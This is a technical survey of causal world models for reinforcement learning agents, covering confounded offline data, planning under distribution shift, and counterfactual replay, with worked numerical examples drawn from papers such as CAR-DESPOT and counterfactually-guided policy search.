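*Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) looks for exact formulas in Atari games. Its motivating example is Pong, where the opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that trained agents use the paddle to locate the ball. The agents play worse when the opponent is hidden.

Their program, COMET, records the screen and the emulator's memory during play and detects the objects on the screen. It then uses symbolic regression to match each property of an object to a memory cell. The ball's height, for example, equals one cell minus 14. Next, COMET looks for the rule that updates that cell. Here the rule adds the value of a second cell, so COMET looks for that cell's rule too, and continues until every relevant cell has one. A language model, GPT-4o, then labels the cells based on the finished equations,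 and it identified the second cell as the ball's vertical speed. The language model doesn't propose equations yet, but Dillies and colleagues plan to have it suggest candidate formulas for the regression.

From one game of about 8,000 steps, COMET correctly found the memory cells for the ball's speed. The game moves the opponent's paddle towards the ball, but COMET found the simpler, incorrect rule that the paddle moves at the ball's speed, which is true on most steps. In Freeway, a road-crossing game, it used a memory cell that nearly always holds −1 in place of the constant −1. Interventions would expose both mistakes. Changing the cell in Freeway, for instance, has no effect on the cars' speed. Dillies and colleagues made such changes by hand to check the results and plan to build this step into the program. COMET also needs access to the emulator's memory, which a physical robot does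 not have.

### Must a capable agent have a causal model?

Most agents learn without anyone giving them a causal graph. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that some of them must still have learned a causal model. They consider an agent that makes one decision to maximise a utility. The environment may shift through *local interventions*, which apply a fixed function to a variable's value, such as setting it to a constant or adding 2, or through mixtures, which pick one of several local interventions at random. The agent knows which shift has occurred and chooses a policy for it. Its *regret* is the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy.

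The theorem says that if the agent has zero regret under all such mixtures, then in almost all environments its policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the utility. If its regret is small, they determine an approximate model. The errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to the regret, and weak arrows may be lost. Conversely, a good causal model is enough to find low-regret policies. The theorem assumes that:

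- the decision doesn't affect the utility by changing the environment, so that diagnosing a patient qualifies but treating one does not;
- no single policy is best under every distribution of the environment's variables;
- the variables have finitely many values and include all common causes;
- whoever extracts the model knows the utility function.

The proof works by calculating probabilities from the points where the agent's decision changes. *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) gives a small example. An agent gets a utility of 1 for correctly guessing A, which is 0 or 1, and we want to know whether another variable, B, affects A. When we tell the agent that B has been set to 0, it guesses 0. When we tell it that A has been set to 1, it guesses 1. We then describe a mixture in which the first intervention happens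 with probability q and the second otherwise. As q rises, the agent switches from guessing 1 to guessing 0 at q = 5/7. Both guesses must be equally good at that point, so 5/7 × P(A=0 | do(B=0)) = 1/2, which gives P(A=0 | do(B=0)) = 0.7. Repeating this with B set to 1 gives a probability of 0.1 that A is 0. These probabilities differ, so B affects A. Once we know the probability table for A, we can use it to find the tables for variables further upstream.

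The first assumption excludes most reinforcement learning, where actions change the state. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, remove it and extend the result to POMDPs. Their workshop paper treats two consecutive time steps as one decision problem and replaces the earlier decision with a fixed policy. If the POMDP is time-homogeneous, the arrows found for these two steps hold for all the others. Without the first assumption, the method requires knowledge of the variables around the decision, including the probability tables of those the decision directly affects within its time step. It also requires optimal policies, and the workshop paper leaves agents with small but nonzero regret to future work.

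The theorem shows that the agent's policies contain the same information as a causal model, but not that the agent stores a graph anywhere. To extract a graph, we would need a list of the variables, the utility function, and the agent's responses to a huge number of hypothetical shifts, including shifts in variables it can't observe. The running time of Ceriscioli and Mohan's algorithm grows exponentially with the number of variables. With eight variables of ten values each, one term in its worst-case bound is about 5 × 10¹⁸. Richens and Everitt tested extraction on simulated environments with only two hidden variables, each with two values.

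We would also have to know that the agent has low regret under all those shifts, and good performance in ordinary conditions doesn't show this. Less demanding abilities may require less knowledge. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent that pursues only immediate results can be optimal without having learned the transition probabilities.

The theorem also implies that if the training data fit two different causal graphs, no learning algorithm can reliably produce an agent that adapts to every shift, because we could use that agent's policies to tell which graph was right.

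## Planning when hidden causes or changed conditions mislead the model

A planner picks the actions that do best in its model, so it tends to pick ones whose value the model overestimates. A model can overestimate an action's value because a hidden cause distorted its data, or because conditions have changed since the data was collected.

### When a log shows the effect of an action

A model trained on a log estimates P(next state | history, action), but a planner needs P(next state | history, do(action)). *WhatIf* derives conditions under which the two are equal. Write h for the recorded history of observations and actions, a for the next action, s′ for the next state, and z for everything hidden that influences s′. Then

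P(s′ | h, a) = Σ_z P(s′ | h, z, a) · P(z | h, a)

P(s′ | h, do(a)) = Σ_z P(s′ | h, z, a) · P(z | h).

The formulas differ only in the last factor. They agree if the logged agent's action is independent of z given the history. This holds when the agent chose its actions from the recorded history alone, with or without independent randomness.

Partial observability alone therefore doesn't bias the model. An agent that can't see the lock is as likely to push a locked door as an unlocked one, so its log gives the correct success rate of 0.8. The equality fails when the log omits a confounder, such as the lock in the porter's case, which affects both whether he pushes and whether the door opens.

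The proof in *WhatIf* also assumes that an action has the same result whether an agent takes it on its own or someone imposes it, and that imposing it leaves the other equations unchanged. Finally, the logged policy must sometimes have taken action a after history h, a condition called positivity. The rover's policy violated positivity because the rover always crept on sand, so its log has no examples of other actions there.

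Gasse, Grasset and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data*, call the harmless case a standard POMDP and the harmful one a privileged POMDP. Recordings of people playing Atari games are probably harmless, since the players know only what they see and hear from the game. Recordings of people driving may be harmful because drivers have a wider view than a car's camera. They brake for somebody waiting to cross, who then walks into the camera's view. A model trained on the video may learn that braking makes pedestrians appear, and a planner designed to avoid collisions may then never brake.

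The missing cause may be in the log, as it was for the model that left out the bears. Bareinboim and colleagues define "no unmeasured confounders" relative to the information that the new policy will use. In their example of a two-stage treatment, the logged choices depend on the patient's state, so the condition holds for new policies that use the state but fails for those that ignore it. We can easily repair this by fitting the model with the state included and then averaging over states.

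When the condition holds, we can evaluate a policy that nobody has tried. One method multiplies the reward of each logged run by the probability of its actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one, then averages the results. Another works backwards from the last decision using conditional averages from the log. In the two-stage example, both methods give the new policy's true expected reward, 0.6757.

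### One log, two environments

More data of the same kind can't make up for a missing cause. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that whenever a POMDP's causal graph allows hidden noise to affect both actions and outcomes, another POMDP with the same graph produces identical logs but responds differently when an agent sets the actions itself.

Their example modifies the shop from earlier, in which a hidden error affects both the manager's decisions and their results. The agent now can't see the stock and receives the same observation every day. In the log, the average reward is 0.1 after every history. An agent choosing its own actions also gets 0.1 in one environment that fits this log, but it gets 0.5 in another because its choices no longer depend on the error.

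Letting the agent see the stock doesn't solve the problem. The average reward in the log is then the same for every action in every state, so an MDP fitted to the log assigns every policy the same value. But when an agent sets the actions itself, the best policy earns 0.82 per step and the opposite policy earns 0.18. Both the logged data and the data an experimenting agent would collect satisfy the Markov property, so checking for it doesn't reveal which kind we have.

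Conversely, two environments can respond identically to an agent's experiments and still produce different logs when other agents act in them. An agent that has perfectly learned the effects of its own actions may therefore be unable to predict what other agents will do.

### Recovering effects from a confounded log

Gasse and colleagues use the example of a door with two buttons and a light. The light is red 60% of the time and green otherwise. Button A opens the door when the light is red, and button B opens it when the light is green. A colour-blind agent should press A, which works 60% of the time.

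Suppose this agent learns by watching somebody who can see the colours but doesn't always use them well. The counts below are made up.

| | Button A | Button B |
|---|---|---|
| Red light (60 times) | 57 presses, all open the door | 3 presses, none open it |
| Green light (40 times) | 20 presses, none open the door | 20 presses, all open it |
| Success rate in the log | 57/77 = 0.74 | 20/23 = 0.87 |
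| Success rate if the agent chooses the button | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The log makes B look better. If it includes the colour of the light, we can correct the error with what Gasse and colleagues call the deconfounding formula:

P(open | do(button)) = Σ_light P(light) · P(open | light, button).

For A this is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. The formula works for any logged policy that sometimes presses each button under each colour.

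Even if nobody recorded the colours, we can use the log to bound each button's success rate. A worked in 57 of the 100 cases and failed in 20. In the other 23 the person pressed B, so we don't know what A would have done. The success rate of A is therefore between 0.57 and 0.80, ignoring sampling error. By the same reasoning, the rate for B is between 0.20 and 0.97. These ranges overlap, so we can't tell from the log which button is better.

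Bareinboim and colleagues prove bounds of this kind for sequences of decisions and use them to speed up online learning, because an agent can drop a policy whose upper bound is too low. The bounds get wider as plans get longer. If each run in the log has ten two-way choices in a row, made evenly at random with no observations in between, any given sequence of choices appears in about one run in a thousand. The lower bound on its success rate is then at most 0.001, and the upper bound is at least 0.999.

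The agent can also press the buttons itself. Suppose it presses each one ten times, and A works six times while B works four times. These twenty presses give the correct ranking. If the agent adds them to the log, A has worked 63 times in 87 (0.724) and B 24 times in 33 (0.727), so B again looks better.

Gasse and colleagues instead fit one model to both datasets, with a marker for which dataset each run comes from. A hidden variable stands for whatever the logged person could see. The environment's equations are the same in both datasets, but the choice of action can depend on the hidden variable only in the logged one. They then compute the effects of actions as if the agent had chosen them. The log still helps because the model has to reproduce it. For example, if only five of the agent's own ten presses of A had worked, the log would still rule out any success rate below 0.57.

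They prove that this method is correct whatever policy the logged person followed, and that with unlimited logged data it gives better guarantees than the agent's own data alone. The published version, *Using Confounded Data in Latent Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Gasse, Grasset and colleagues, 2023), tests the method on synthetic problems. Adding confounded data with the correction reduced the amount of experience the agent had to collect itself, whereas adding them naively increased it.

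When the agent can't experiment, other measurements, called proxy variables, may be able to stand in for the hidden cause. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) considers a hidden context that affects both the logged actions and their results, and uses proxy variables to compute expected rewards from observed quantities alone. In *Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Confounded POMDPs*, Hong, Qi and Xu show how to recover the effect of any action on both rewards and later transitions, provided that the log covers enough of the relevant behaviour and other technical conditions hold. Neither approach assumes that nothing is hidden, but both need assumptions about how the hidden cause relates to what we can measure.

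### A robot beside a magnet

In *CAR-DESPOT*, Cannizzaro and Kunze (2023) show how confounding can mislead a robot's planner. Their simulated robot has to cross a small grid from cell (0,0) to cell (0,3) to inspect a piece of equipment. The shortest route, three moves up the left-hand edge, passes through (0,2), where an electromagnet in the neighbouring cell disturbs the robot's sense of direction. The robot can't detect this error, which changes at random at every step. Each move also has a 5% chance of drifting left of the intended direction and a 5% chance of drifting right.

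The observational data describe a robot acting on reflex, and its reflexes at (0,2) depend on the error:

| | Error −90° | No error | Error +90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of this error | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Reflex is "up" | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Reflex is "right" | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Reflex is "left" | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Reflex is "down" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Chance that "up" takes the robot up | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

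The last row follows from the drift. Without an error, "up" moves the robot up unless it drifts. With an error, the robot sets off sideways and moves up only if it drifts upward.

If the robot chooses "up" deliberately, its choice doesn't depend on the error, so the move succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73. When it acts on reflex, the robot goes up mostly when its heading is wrong. It goes up with probability 0.1 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.21, and only 0.04 of that comes from steps without an error. The heading is therefore right in 19% of the logged "up" moves, so they succeed with probability 0.19 × 0.9 + 0.81 × 0.05, or about 0.21. Cannizzaro and Kunze obtained values of 0.7229 and 0.1914 by random sampling from their learned model.

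Their planner, CAR-DESPOT, extends AR-DESPOT, which replans at every step. AR-DESPOT builds a tree of possible futures from the current belief, branching on each action and observation. To keep the tree manageable, it follows a limited number of randomly sampled scenarios (500 in this study) and explores the promising branches first. CAR-DESPOT does the same but simulates each move with the interventional probabilities. Cannizzaro (2025), in *Causal Artificial Intelligence for Robust Robot Reasoning under Uncertainty*, describes this as the first extension of online POMDP planning to confounded dynamics.

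To get those probabilities, Cannizzaro and Kunze assume that the causal graph is known and that a survey team measures the magnet's effect with extra sensors before the robot works alone. They fitted 106 parameters to 800,000 simulated records and recovered the probabilities of the three errors to within 0.001. As with the light and the buttons, recording the confounder makes the correction possible. The comparison planner's weakness is its probabilities, since an ordinary POMDP planner would also have used 0.73 if its transition table had come from experiments.

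Cannizzaro and Kunze ran each planner 100 times with the learned model and 100 times with the true one. The table shows the mean total reward, with standard errors in brackets. The last column gives the gap between the two means divided by its standard error, which is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors.

| Model used for planning | CAR-DESPOT | Planner using observational probabilities | Gap | Gap in standard errors |
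|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 21.93 (9.21) | 0.74 (7.73) | 21.19 | 1.8 |
| True | 15.54 (9.34) | 10.81 (8.53) | 4.73 | 0.4 |

Neither gap reaches two standard errors, the usual minimum for ruling out chance. The results are noisy because most runs end with either a reward of 100 for reaching the goal or a penalty of 50 for a collision. CAR-DESPOT's mean differs by 6.39 between the learned model and the true one, although the two models are nearly identical.

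The choice of route is much clearer evidence that the correction changed the plan. With the learned model, CAR-DESPOT took the short left-hand route in all 100 runs, while the other planner took it in only 4 because it underestimated the value of "up" at (0,2). CAR-DESPOT reached the goal 53 times and the other planner 42 times, but the trial was too small to measure how much the change helped.

Cannizzaro and Kunze say planning was also far too slow for a robot working in real time. Each step took 150 seconds of search on a desktop computer, for a problem with 12 states, 4 actions and 30 possible observations.

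One objection to the whole approach, which they acknowledge, is that the policy with the best interventional value may not be the best policy available. The robot's reflex carries information about the hidden error, and an interventional policy does not use it. Suppose the robot can notice which action it is about to take. If it is about to go left or right, which happens 74% of the time, its heading is almost certainly correct, and going up instead succeeds with probability 0.88. If it is about to go up, its heading is probably wrong. Going up would then succeed with probability 0.21, but choosing "right" takes the robot up with probability 0.37, because an error of +90° turns "right" into "up".

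A robot that chooses "right" whenever its reflex is "up", and "up" the rest of the time, moves up with probability 0.76, compared with 0.73 if it always chooses "up". Bareinboim and colleagues call such policies counterfactual because they depend on what would happen if the agent took a different action from the one it was inclined to take. To follow such a policy, an agent must be able to register its inclination without acting on it. Cannizzaro and Kunze's planner, CAR-DESPOT, doesn't do this, although they expect that it would improve the planner.

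### Changed conditions as interventions

The magnet behaved the same way during the survey and the mission. If someone had replaced it with a stronger one in between, even the correct interventional probabilities would have been out of date. Ceriscioli and Mohan study planning when the environment may have changed and the agent isn't told how.

They represent a change as an intervention on one or more variables of a causal POMDP. Unlike do(A = a), which fixes a variable's value, this intervention alters the probabilities in the variable's table. It takes the form of a square matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability of turning value i into value j. Each row adds up to 1, which makes the matrix *row-stochastic*. The new probability of value j is

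P(X = xⱼ | parents; σ) = Σᵢ pᵢⱼ · P(X = xᵢ | parents),

where σ is the name of the shift. The paper calls the environment under a particular shift a *domain*, and the original environment, with no shift, also counts as one.

Suppose a rover's attempt to move succeeds with probability 0.9 on normal ground and 0.5 on ice. A matrix that turns the first case into the second is

| | becomes "moves" | becomes "stuck" |
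|---|---|---|
| "moves" | 5/9 | 4/9 |
| "stuck" | 0 | 1 |

since 0.9 × 5/9 = 0.5. Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that some matrix of this kind can turn any distribution into any other. Their proof makes every row equal to the new distribution. It does this separately for each setting of the parents, so a shift that affects flat ground and slopes differently may need several matrices.

Usually more than one matrix fits. A matrix with all four entries equal to 1/2 also turns 0.9 into 0.5. But for places where the rover used to succeed with probability 0.7, the first matrix gives 0.39 and the second gives 0.5. So knowing how the shift affects one kind of ground isn't enough to determine how it affects another.

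If the agent knows which shift has occurred, it updates the affected tables and solves an ordinary POMDP.

### Inferring the state and the conditions together

If the agent doesn't know which shift has occurred, it keeps a joint belief b(s, σ), which gives a probability to every combination of state and shift. After action a and observation o, the new belief is

b′(s′, σ) = O(s′, o) · Σₛ b(s, σ) · ∏ᵢ Tᵢ(v′ᵢ | a, parents; σ) / P(o | a, b).

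This is the usual belief update, using each shift's transition tables, so the shifts under which the observation was more likely become more probable.

Suppose the rover starts out considering normal ground and ice equally likely, and can see whether it has moved. Its first attempt to move fails. Failure has probability 0.1 on normal ground and 0.5 on ice, so the rover's belief that it is on normal ground falls to (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.17. A second failure lowers it to about 0.04.

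| | Normal ground | Ice | Chance that the next move succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| After one failed move | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| After two failed moves | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.52 |

The belief has to be joint because position and ground become linked as soon as the rover moves without seeing the result. After one unseen attempt, the probability that the rover is on ice and stuck is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With separate beliefs, the rover would assign probability 0.3 to being stuck and 0.5 to being on ice, and multiplying them would give only 0.15. When the rover later learns its position, the joint belief lets it draw the right conclusion about the ground.

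Some actions cannot distinguish between certain shifts. If worn tyres also reduced the success rate of driving to 0.5, the rover could not tell them from ice by driving, however many times it tried. But if creeping succeeded with probability 0.8 on ice and 0.5 with worn tyres, creeping would help the rover tell which was more likely. If it initially considered the two equally likely, one failed attempt to creep would lower its belief in ice to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 0.29.

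The update assumes the shift stays the same. Each failed move divides the odds on normal ground by 5, while each success multiplies them by only 1.8. If the rover fails ten times on ice and the ice then melts, it needs 28 successes in a row to get back to even odds. When conditions come and go, it is better to model them as a state variable, as we did earlier with firm and sandy ground.

The update can also mistake confounding for a shift. If the robot beside the magnet expected "up" to succeed 21% of the time, based on its logs, but found that it succeeded 73% of the time, it would wrongly conclude that conditions had changed. To prevent this, the probabilities for every candidate domain must describe the effects of chosen actions.

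### Planning with the joint belief

The *value function* of a POMDP gives the best expected total reward from each belief. For plans with a fixed number of steps, it is piecewise linear and convex, meaning it is the maximum of a finite set of linear functions. Many POMDP planners rely on this property, which lets them store each linear function as a list of numbers called an α-vector.

Suppose the rover gets a reward of 1 for a successful move and 0.6 for taking a detour on any ground. If it believes the ground is normal with probability p, the expected reward for driving is 0.9p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.4p. The α-vector for driving is (0.9, 0.5) and the one for the detour is (0.6, 0.6). With one decision left, the value function is the larger of 0.5 + 0.4p and 0.6, which are equal at p = 0.25. A rover that starts at even odds should therefore drive, but take the detour after one failed move.

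With two decisions left, driving is also a test, like the push on the locked door. At p = 0.22, two detours are worth 1.20. Driving once, and again only if the first attempt succeeds, is worth 1.21. So the rover should drive, although it would take the detour with only one decision left.

Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that the value function remains piecewise linear and convex in the joint belief when the shift is unknown. The proof is by induction on the number of steps left:

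1. With one action left, the value of each action is its average reward under the belief. That is linear in the belief, and the value function is the maximum over the actions.
2. Suppose the claim holds for plans that are one step shorter. The value of an action is then its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the updated belief, averaged over the possible observations.
3. The belief update divides by the probability of the observation, which would spoil the linearity. But averaging over observations multiplies by the same probability, so the two cancel.
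4. Each action, combined with a choice of follow-up plan for each observation, therefore has a value that is linear in the current belief. The value function is the maximum of these values.

Ceriscioli and Mohan note that this property can fail under general forms of ambiguity about the transition probabilities. It holds here because the agent assigns a probability to each shift, so the shift acts like one more hidden state variable that never changes. With a finite list of possible shifts, the theorem is close to the classical result for ordinary POMDPs. The paper also allows a continuous range of shifts, in which case each α-vector becomes a function over that range, and a program would need to approximate it.

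Ceriscioli and Mohan say that the theorem keeps planning tractable, in the sense that algorithms based on α-vectors still apply. The theorem doesn't limit how many vectors those algorithms need. Each further step can require a vector for every combination of an action and a way of assigning existing vectors to observations. With two actions and two observations, the number can grow from 2 to 8, then 128, then 32,768. For a rover with four actions and eleven possible camera readings, a two-step plan can require 4 × 4¹¹ vectors, or about 17 million. Planners discard vectors that are never the best, which often removes most of them, but the theorem doesn't limit how many remain. Each vector also needs an entry for every combination of state and shift, so ten possible shifts make it ten times as long.

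The paper contains proofs but no experiments, so it does not show how large a problem the method can handle, or how well an agent would do if the real change were not among the shifts it had considered.

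## Simulating what another action would have done

A planner simulates actions before the agent takes them. An agent can also revisit a recorded episode and simulate a different action. This simulation must keep the chance events that shaped the episode, but most world models resample them.

### Fresh rollouts and replayed episodes

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamerV3, an agent whose policy learns only from fresh rollouts of a world model. The model compresses each image or sensor reading into a short code and predicts the next code, the reward and whether the episode continues. Each rollout starts from a recorded moment. For the next 16 steps, the policy picks the actions and the model draws each new code at random from its predictions. Another network estimates the rewards beyond that point. With a single configuration,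 DreamerV3 outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks. It was also the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data or a staged curriculum.

Its successor, Dreamer 4, learns without playing the game. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play and started one rollout from each recorded context. The agent obtained diamonds in 0.7% of hour-long test episodes, which no earlier agent had managed from recordings alone. Human players also attempted 16 tasks inside the model, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and completed 14.

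These rollouts start in a recorded situation but ignore what happened next, so they predict the effect of taking an action from that situation. A paper with "counterfactual" in its title may do only this. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026) uses the word for rollouts that also sample each future afresh.

For the rover that got stuck driving on sand, creeping works 90% of the time in fresh rollouts, but under one of the two equations we considered for creeping, it had only a 2/3 chance of working on the patch where the rover got stuck. *Look Back* (2026) makes the general point that simulating a new future mixes the action's effect with luck, while editing the recorded experience isolates the effect.

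### Counterfactually-guided policy search

Buesing and colleagues built a training method on replayed episodes. It relies on their result that any POMDP has an equivalent structural causal model, and it works as follows:

1. *Record an episode.* A policy, usually a slightly outdated copy of the one in training, acts in the real environment.
2. *Replay it under the policy in training.* This takes the usual three steps of a counterfactual. The model draws the noise from its distribution given everything in the record, swaps in the new policy, and reruns its equations while adding up the rewards.
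3. *Improve the policy.* Training makes the actions in each replay more likely, with weight e^G for a replay whose total reward is G.

The procedure then repeats with new episodes. If a stronger planner chooses the actions during the replay, the weight also includes the replay's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the planner. To evaluate a policy without improving it, we stop after the replay and average the total rewards.

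With a perfect model, this average is unbiased. The proof uses the fact that changing the policy doesn't change the noise distribution. Write h for a recorded episode and u for the noise. If we pick an episode at random and then draw the noise given that episode, the noise has the distribution

Σ_h P(h) · P(u | h) = P(u),

which is the distribution that fresh rollouts use. Suppose an agent pushes 100 doors and 20 stay shut. It infers 20 locked doors and 80 unlocked ones, the correct proportions for testing any other policy. If it had used the key on all 100, it would have learned nothing about the locks, and its belief in "locked" would have stayed at 0.2 for each door. The average is the same. But the agent has to replay a fair sample of its episodes. If it replayed only the failed pushes, it would conclude that every door is locked.

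So with a perfect model, replaying episodes gives no better answer on average than running fresh rollouts. Replaying should help when the model has the right equations but the wrong noise distribution. Suppose that in the agent's model, half of all doors are locked. A push then works half the time in fresh rollouts. When the agent replays its 100 pushes, each episode reveals whether the door was locked, so the estimate is the correct 0.8. Replaying 100 uses of the key would leave the estimate at 0.5, because those episodes contain no evidence about the lock.

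### The Sokoban experiment

Buesing and colleagues tested the method on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes three boxes onto three targets on a 10 by 10 grid. The agent can't pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent always sees the 3 by 3 area around it, but at each step every tile outside that area appears empty with probability 0.9, whatever it contains. A tile outside the area stays hidden through ten observations with probability 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, and through a full 50-step episode with probability 0.005.

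Moves in Sokoban involve no chance, so the starting layout is the only noise the model has to infer. The experimenters recorded episodes of random play and used them to estimate the rewards of three other policies, which ranged from almost perfect to almost random. One network learned to generate layouts without seeing any of the recorded episode, as an ordinary model would. Others learned to infer the layout from 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 steps of the episode.

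The generated layouts were often unsolvable, because solvability depends on the whole grid, and estimates based on them had large errors. The error fell as the network used more of the episode, and estimates from full episodes were accurate. The previous section's method, which reweights the logged rewards by how probable the new policy makes the logged actions, gave relative errors above 0.8 for all three policies, because random play differs too much from them.

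The method also trained better policies. For each recorded episode, it inferred one layout and ran ten replays on it, at first with help from a pretrained expert policy. The resulting policy outperformed one trained on generated layouts and one trained on layouts inferred from the first observation alone. It also outperformed a model-free agent with the same amount of real experience, but that agent wasn't given the rules of the game.

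The main reservation about the experiment is that Buesing and colleagues gave the model the true transition, observation and reward functions, and the networks saw the true layouts during training. The results show that hindsight can compensate for a poor noise distribution when the rest of the model is correct, but not that an agent could also learn the equations, or learn to infer the noise without ever seeing its true values. Sokoban's fixed rules also determine what another move would have done on the same layout, whereas in the example of the rover on sand, two equations with the same transition table gave different answers.

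Inferring noise is much easier when the model itself generated the recorded episode. *Twin Rollouts* (2026) works with interactive video models, which turn random numbers into frames. The program stores those numbers during a rollout and reuses them with different actions, so the inference step is exact. No such numbers are stored for a real recording, and methods that infer them from the frames are only approximate.

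### Comparing two plans under the same noise

Sharing noise is useful even without a recorded episode. An agent that wants to compare two plans can draw fresh noise and run both plans with it, a technique that statisticians call common random numbers. Let J_a and J_b be the total rewards of the two plans, with standard deviations σ_a and σ_b and correlation ρ. The variance of the difference is

Var(J_a − J_b) = σ_a² + σ_b² − 2ρσ_aσ_b.

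With separate noise for each plan, the last term is zero. If both standard deviations equal σ, the variance is 2σ² with separate noise and 2σ²(1 − ρ) with shared noise. Averaging over M pairs of rollouts divides either variance by M, so shared noise reaches the same precision with 1 − ρ times as many rollouts. *WhatIf* derives this factor for robot planning. If σ is 10 and we want a standard error of 1, we need 200 rollouts of each plan with separate noise, but only 20 with shared noise and a correlation of 0.9.

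The correlation tends to be high when the plans are similar and most of the variation comes from things they share, such as the weight of the object a robot is pushing. A planner that refines its best candidates compares plans like these. Shared noise also cancels some of the model's errors. If the model overestimates both plans by the same amount in a given situation, the difference between them is still correct.

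The gain from shared noise depends on the equations as well as the plans. In the rover example, score a successful move as 1 and a failed one as 0, and suppose driving on sand fails when U is below 0.3. With separate noise, the difference in score between creeping and driving has a variance of 0.30. If creeping fails when U is below 0.1, shared noise reduces this to 0.16. If creeping fails when U is above 0.9, the two outcomes are negatively correlated and shared noise raises the variance to 0.36. The average difference is 0.2 in every case, so sharing noise affects how many rollouts we need but not which action is better on average. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) makes the same point about simulated economies, and *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) gives a counterexample to the claim that pairing always reduces variance.

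Two rollouts that start from the same random seed can still have different noise. If one plan leads to an event that uses an extra random number, every later draw in that rollout shifts by one place. *Twin Rollouts* prevents this by attaching each draw to a time step.

A related method for robots, *Rollback* (2026), resets a learned model to critical decision points and simulates alternative actions from there. It then compares the outcomes to identify which decisions contributed to a success.

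### Learning only what the action changes

A choice between actions depends only on how their results differ, so a model can learn just those differences. Chen, Wang and Li (2026), in *Counterfactual Quotient Models*, train such a model in a simulator. They copy the simulator's state once for each possible action and run every copy for 12 steps with the same noise and the same later actions, so only the first action differs. For each observed variable, they sum its discounted values in each copy, then subtract the average sum across all copies. If three actions give sums of 5, 7 and 9 for a variable, the network is trained to predict −2, 0 and 2. A disturbance that adds 100 to all three sums leaves these targets unchanged.

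The trained model can rank actions for any reward that is a weighted sum of the observed variables. To do this, we apply the weights to the predicted differences, with no further training. For other rewards, the ranking is approximate.

Chen and colleagues tested this on four simulated bodies. They added 64 background variables that no action affects and mixed them into every number the model observes. The table shows the percentage of times each model picked the best first action for rewards not used in training.

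| Body | Quotient model | World model of the same design | Value predictor trained on 32 rewards | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 99.98 | 25.2 | 99.0 | 33.3 |
| Reacher | 95.5 | 26.0 | 85.3 | 20 |
| Cheetah | 64.1 | 26.9 | 61.2 | 20 |
| Walker | 31.3 | 29.9 | 26.7 | 20 |

The quotient model's large lead over the world model partly reflects the design of the test. Both models had to pass their predictions through a layer of eight numbers, which is too few to represent the 64 background variables that only the world model had to predict. The value predictor, which learns the value of each action directly from example rewards, is a stronger baseline, and its confidence intervals overlap with the quotient model's on Reacher and Cheetah. On Walker, the quotient model's predicted differences were slightly less accurate than predicting no difference.

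The test scored a single choice followed by random actions, so it doesn't show that the model can control walking. Training also needs a simulator that can return to the same state and reuse the same noise, which a physical robot can't do. Despite its name, the model predicts the effects of interventions. It learns the average difference an action makes over all the noise that might occur, not the difference in one recorded episode. It also discards information that a safety monitor might need, such as a background change unrelated to the robot.

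### Recombining recorded transitions

An older method, from *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (Pitis, Creager and Garg, 2020), produces new transitions without simulating anything. In the paper's example of a robot with two arms, the full causal graph connects the arms because they can collide, but they are usually too far apart to affect each other. In those states the *local causal graph*, the graph of influences active in a given state, splits into two parts.

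The method takes two recorded transitions in which the arms are apart. It combines the left arm's state, action and next state from one with the right arm's from the other. Then it checks the local graph of the result and discards the new transition if the arms would now interact. Each arm keeps the next state it actually reached, which already includes the effect of the noise, so the method doesn't have to infer the noise. From n transitions with m separate parts, it can produce up to nᵐ combinations, so a thousand recordings of the two arms can yield up to a million.

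In a simulated game of Pong, an agent trained on 25,000 recorded transitions succeeded 13.2% of the time. Adding an equal number of transitions from a learned simulation model raised this to 18.5%, while adding an equal number of recombined transitions instead raised it to 43.8%. With 250,000 recorded transitions, the success rate was 78.2% without added data, 77.9% with transitions from the model, and 85.0% with recombined transitions, so the benefit was smaller with more real data.

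Another experiment, with balls bouncing around a box, suggests why recombining can work better than simulating. When Pitis and colleagues used a network only to identify which objects were interacting, the agent learned faster than it did from real data alone. When they used the same network to generate the transitions, the agent did poorly. Recognising that two objects don't affect each other can be easier than predicting where each will go.

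The method needs a state that is already divided into objects, and in the ball experiment it did less well with a learned local graph than with the true one. Recombined data also over-represent moments when no objects touch. In Pong, success was slightly lower with five recombined transitions per real one than with three. The mechanisms must also match, so an object's motion in a room with an icy floor can't replace its motion in a dry room unless the floor is swapped along with the object. *MoCoDA* (2022) extends the approach with a learned model, which lets the designer choose the states for which to generate transitions.

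### Signs that rollouts have gone wrong

The simplest check on a replay is to keep the recorded actions unchanged. If the equations and noise are right, the model must reproduce the recorded episode. Passing this check doesn't prove that the equations are right, since both equations for the creeping rover pass it.

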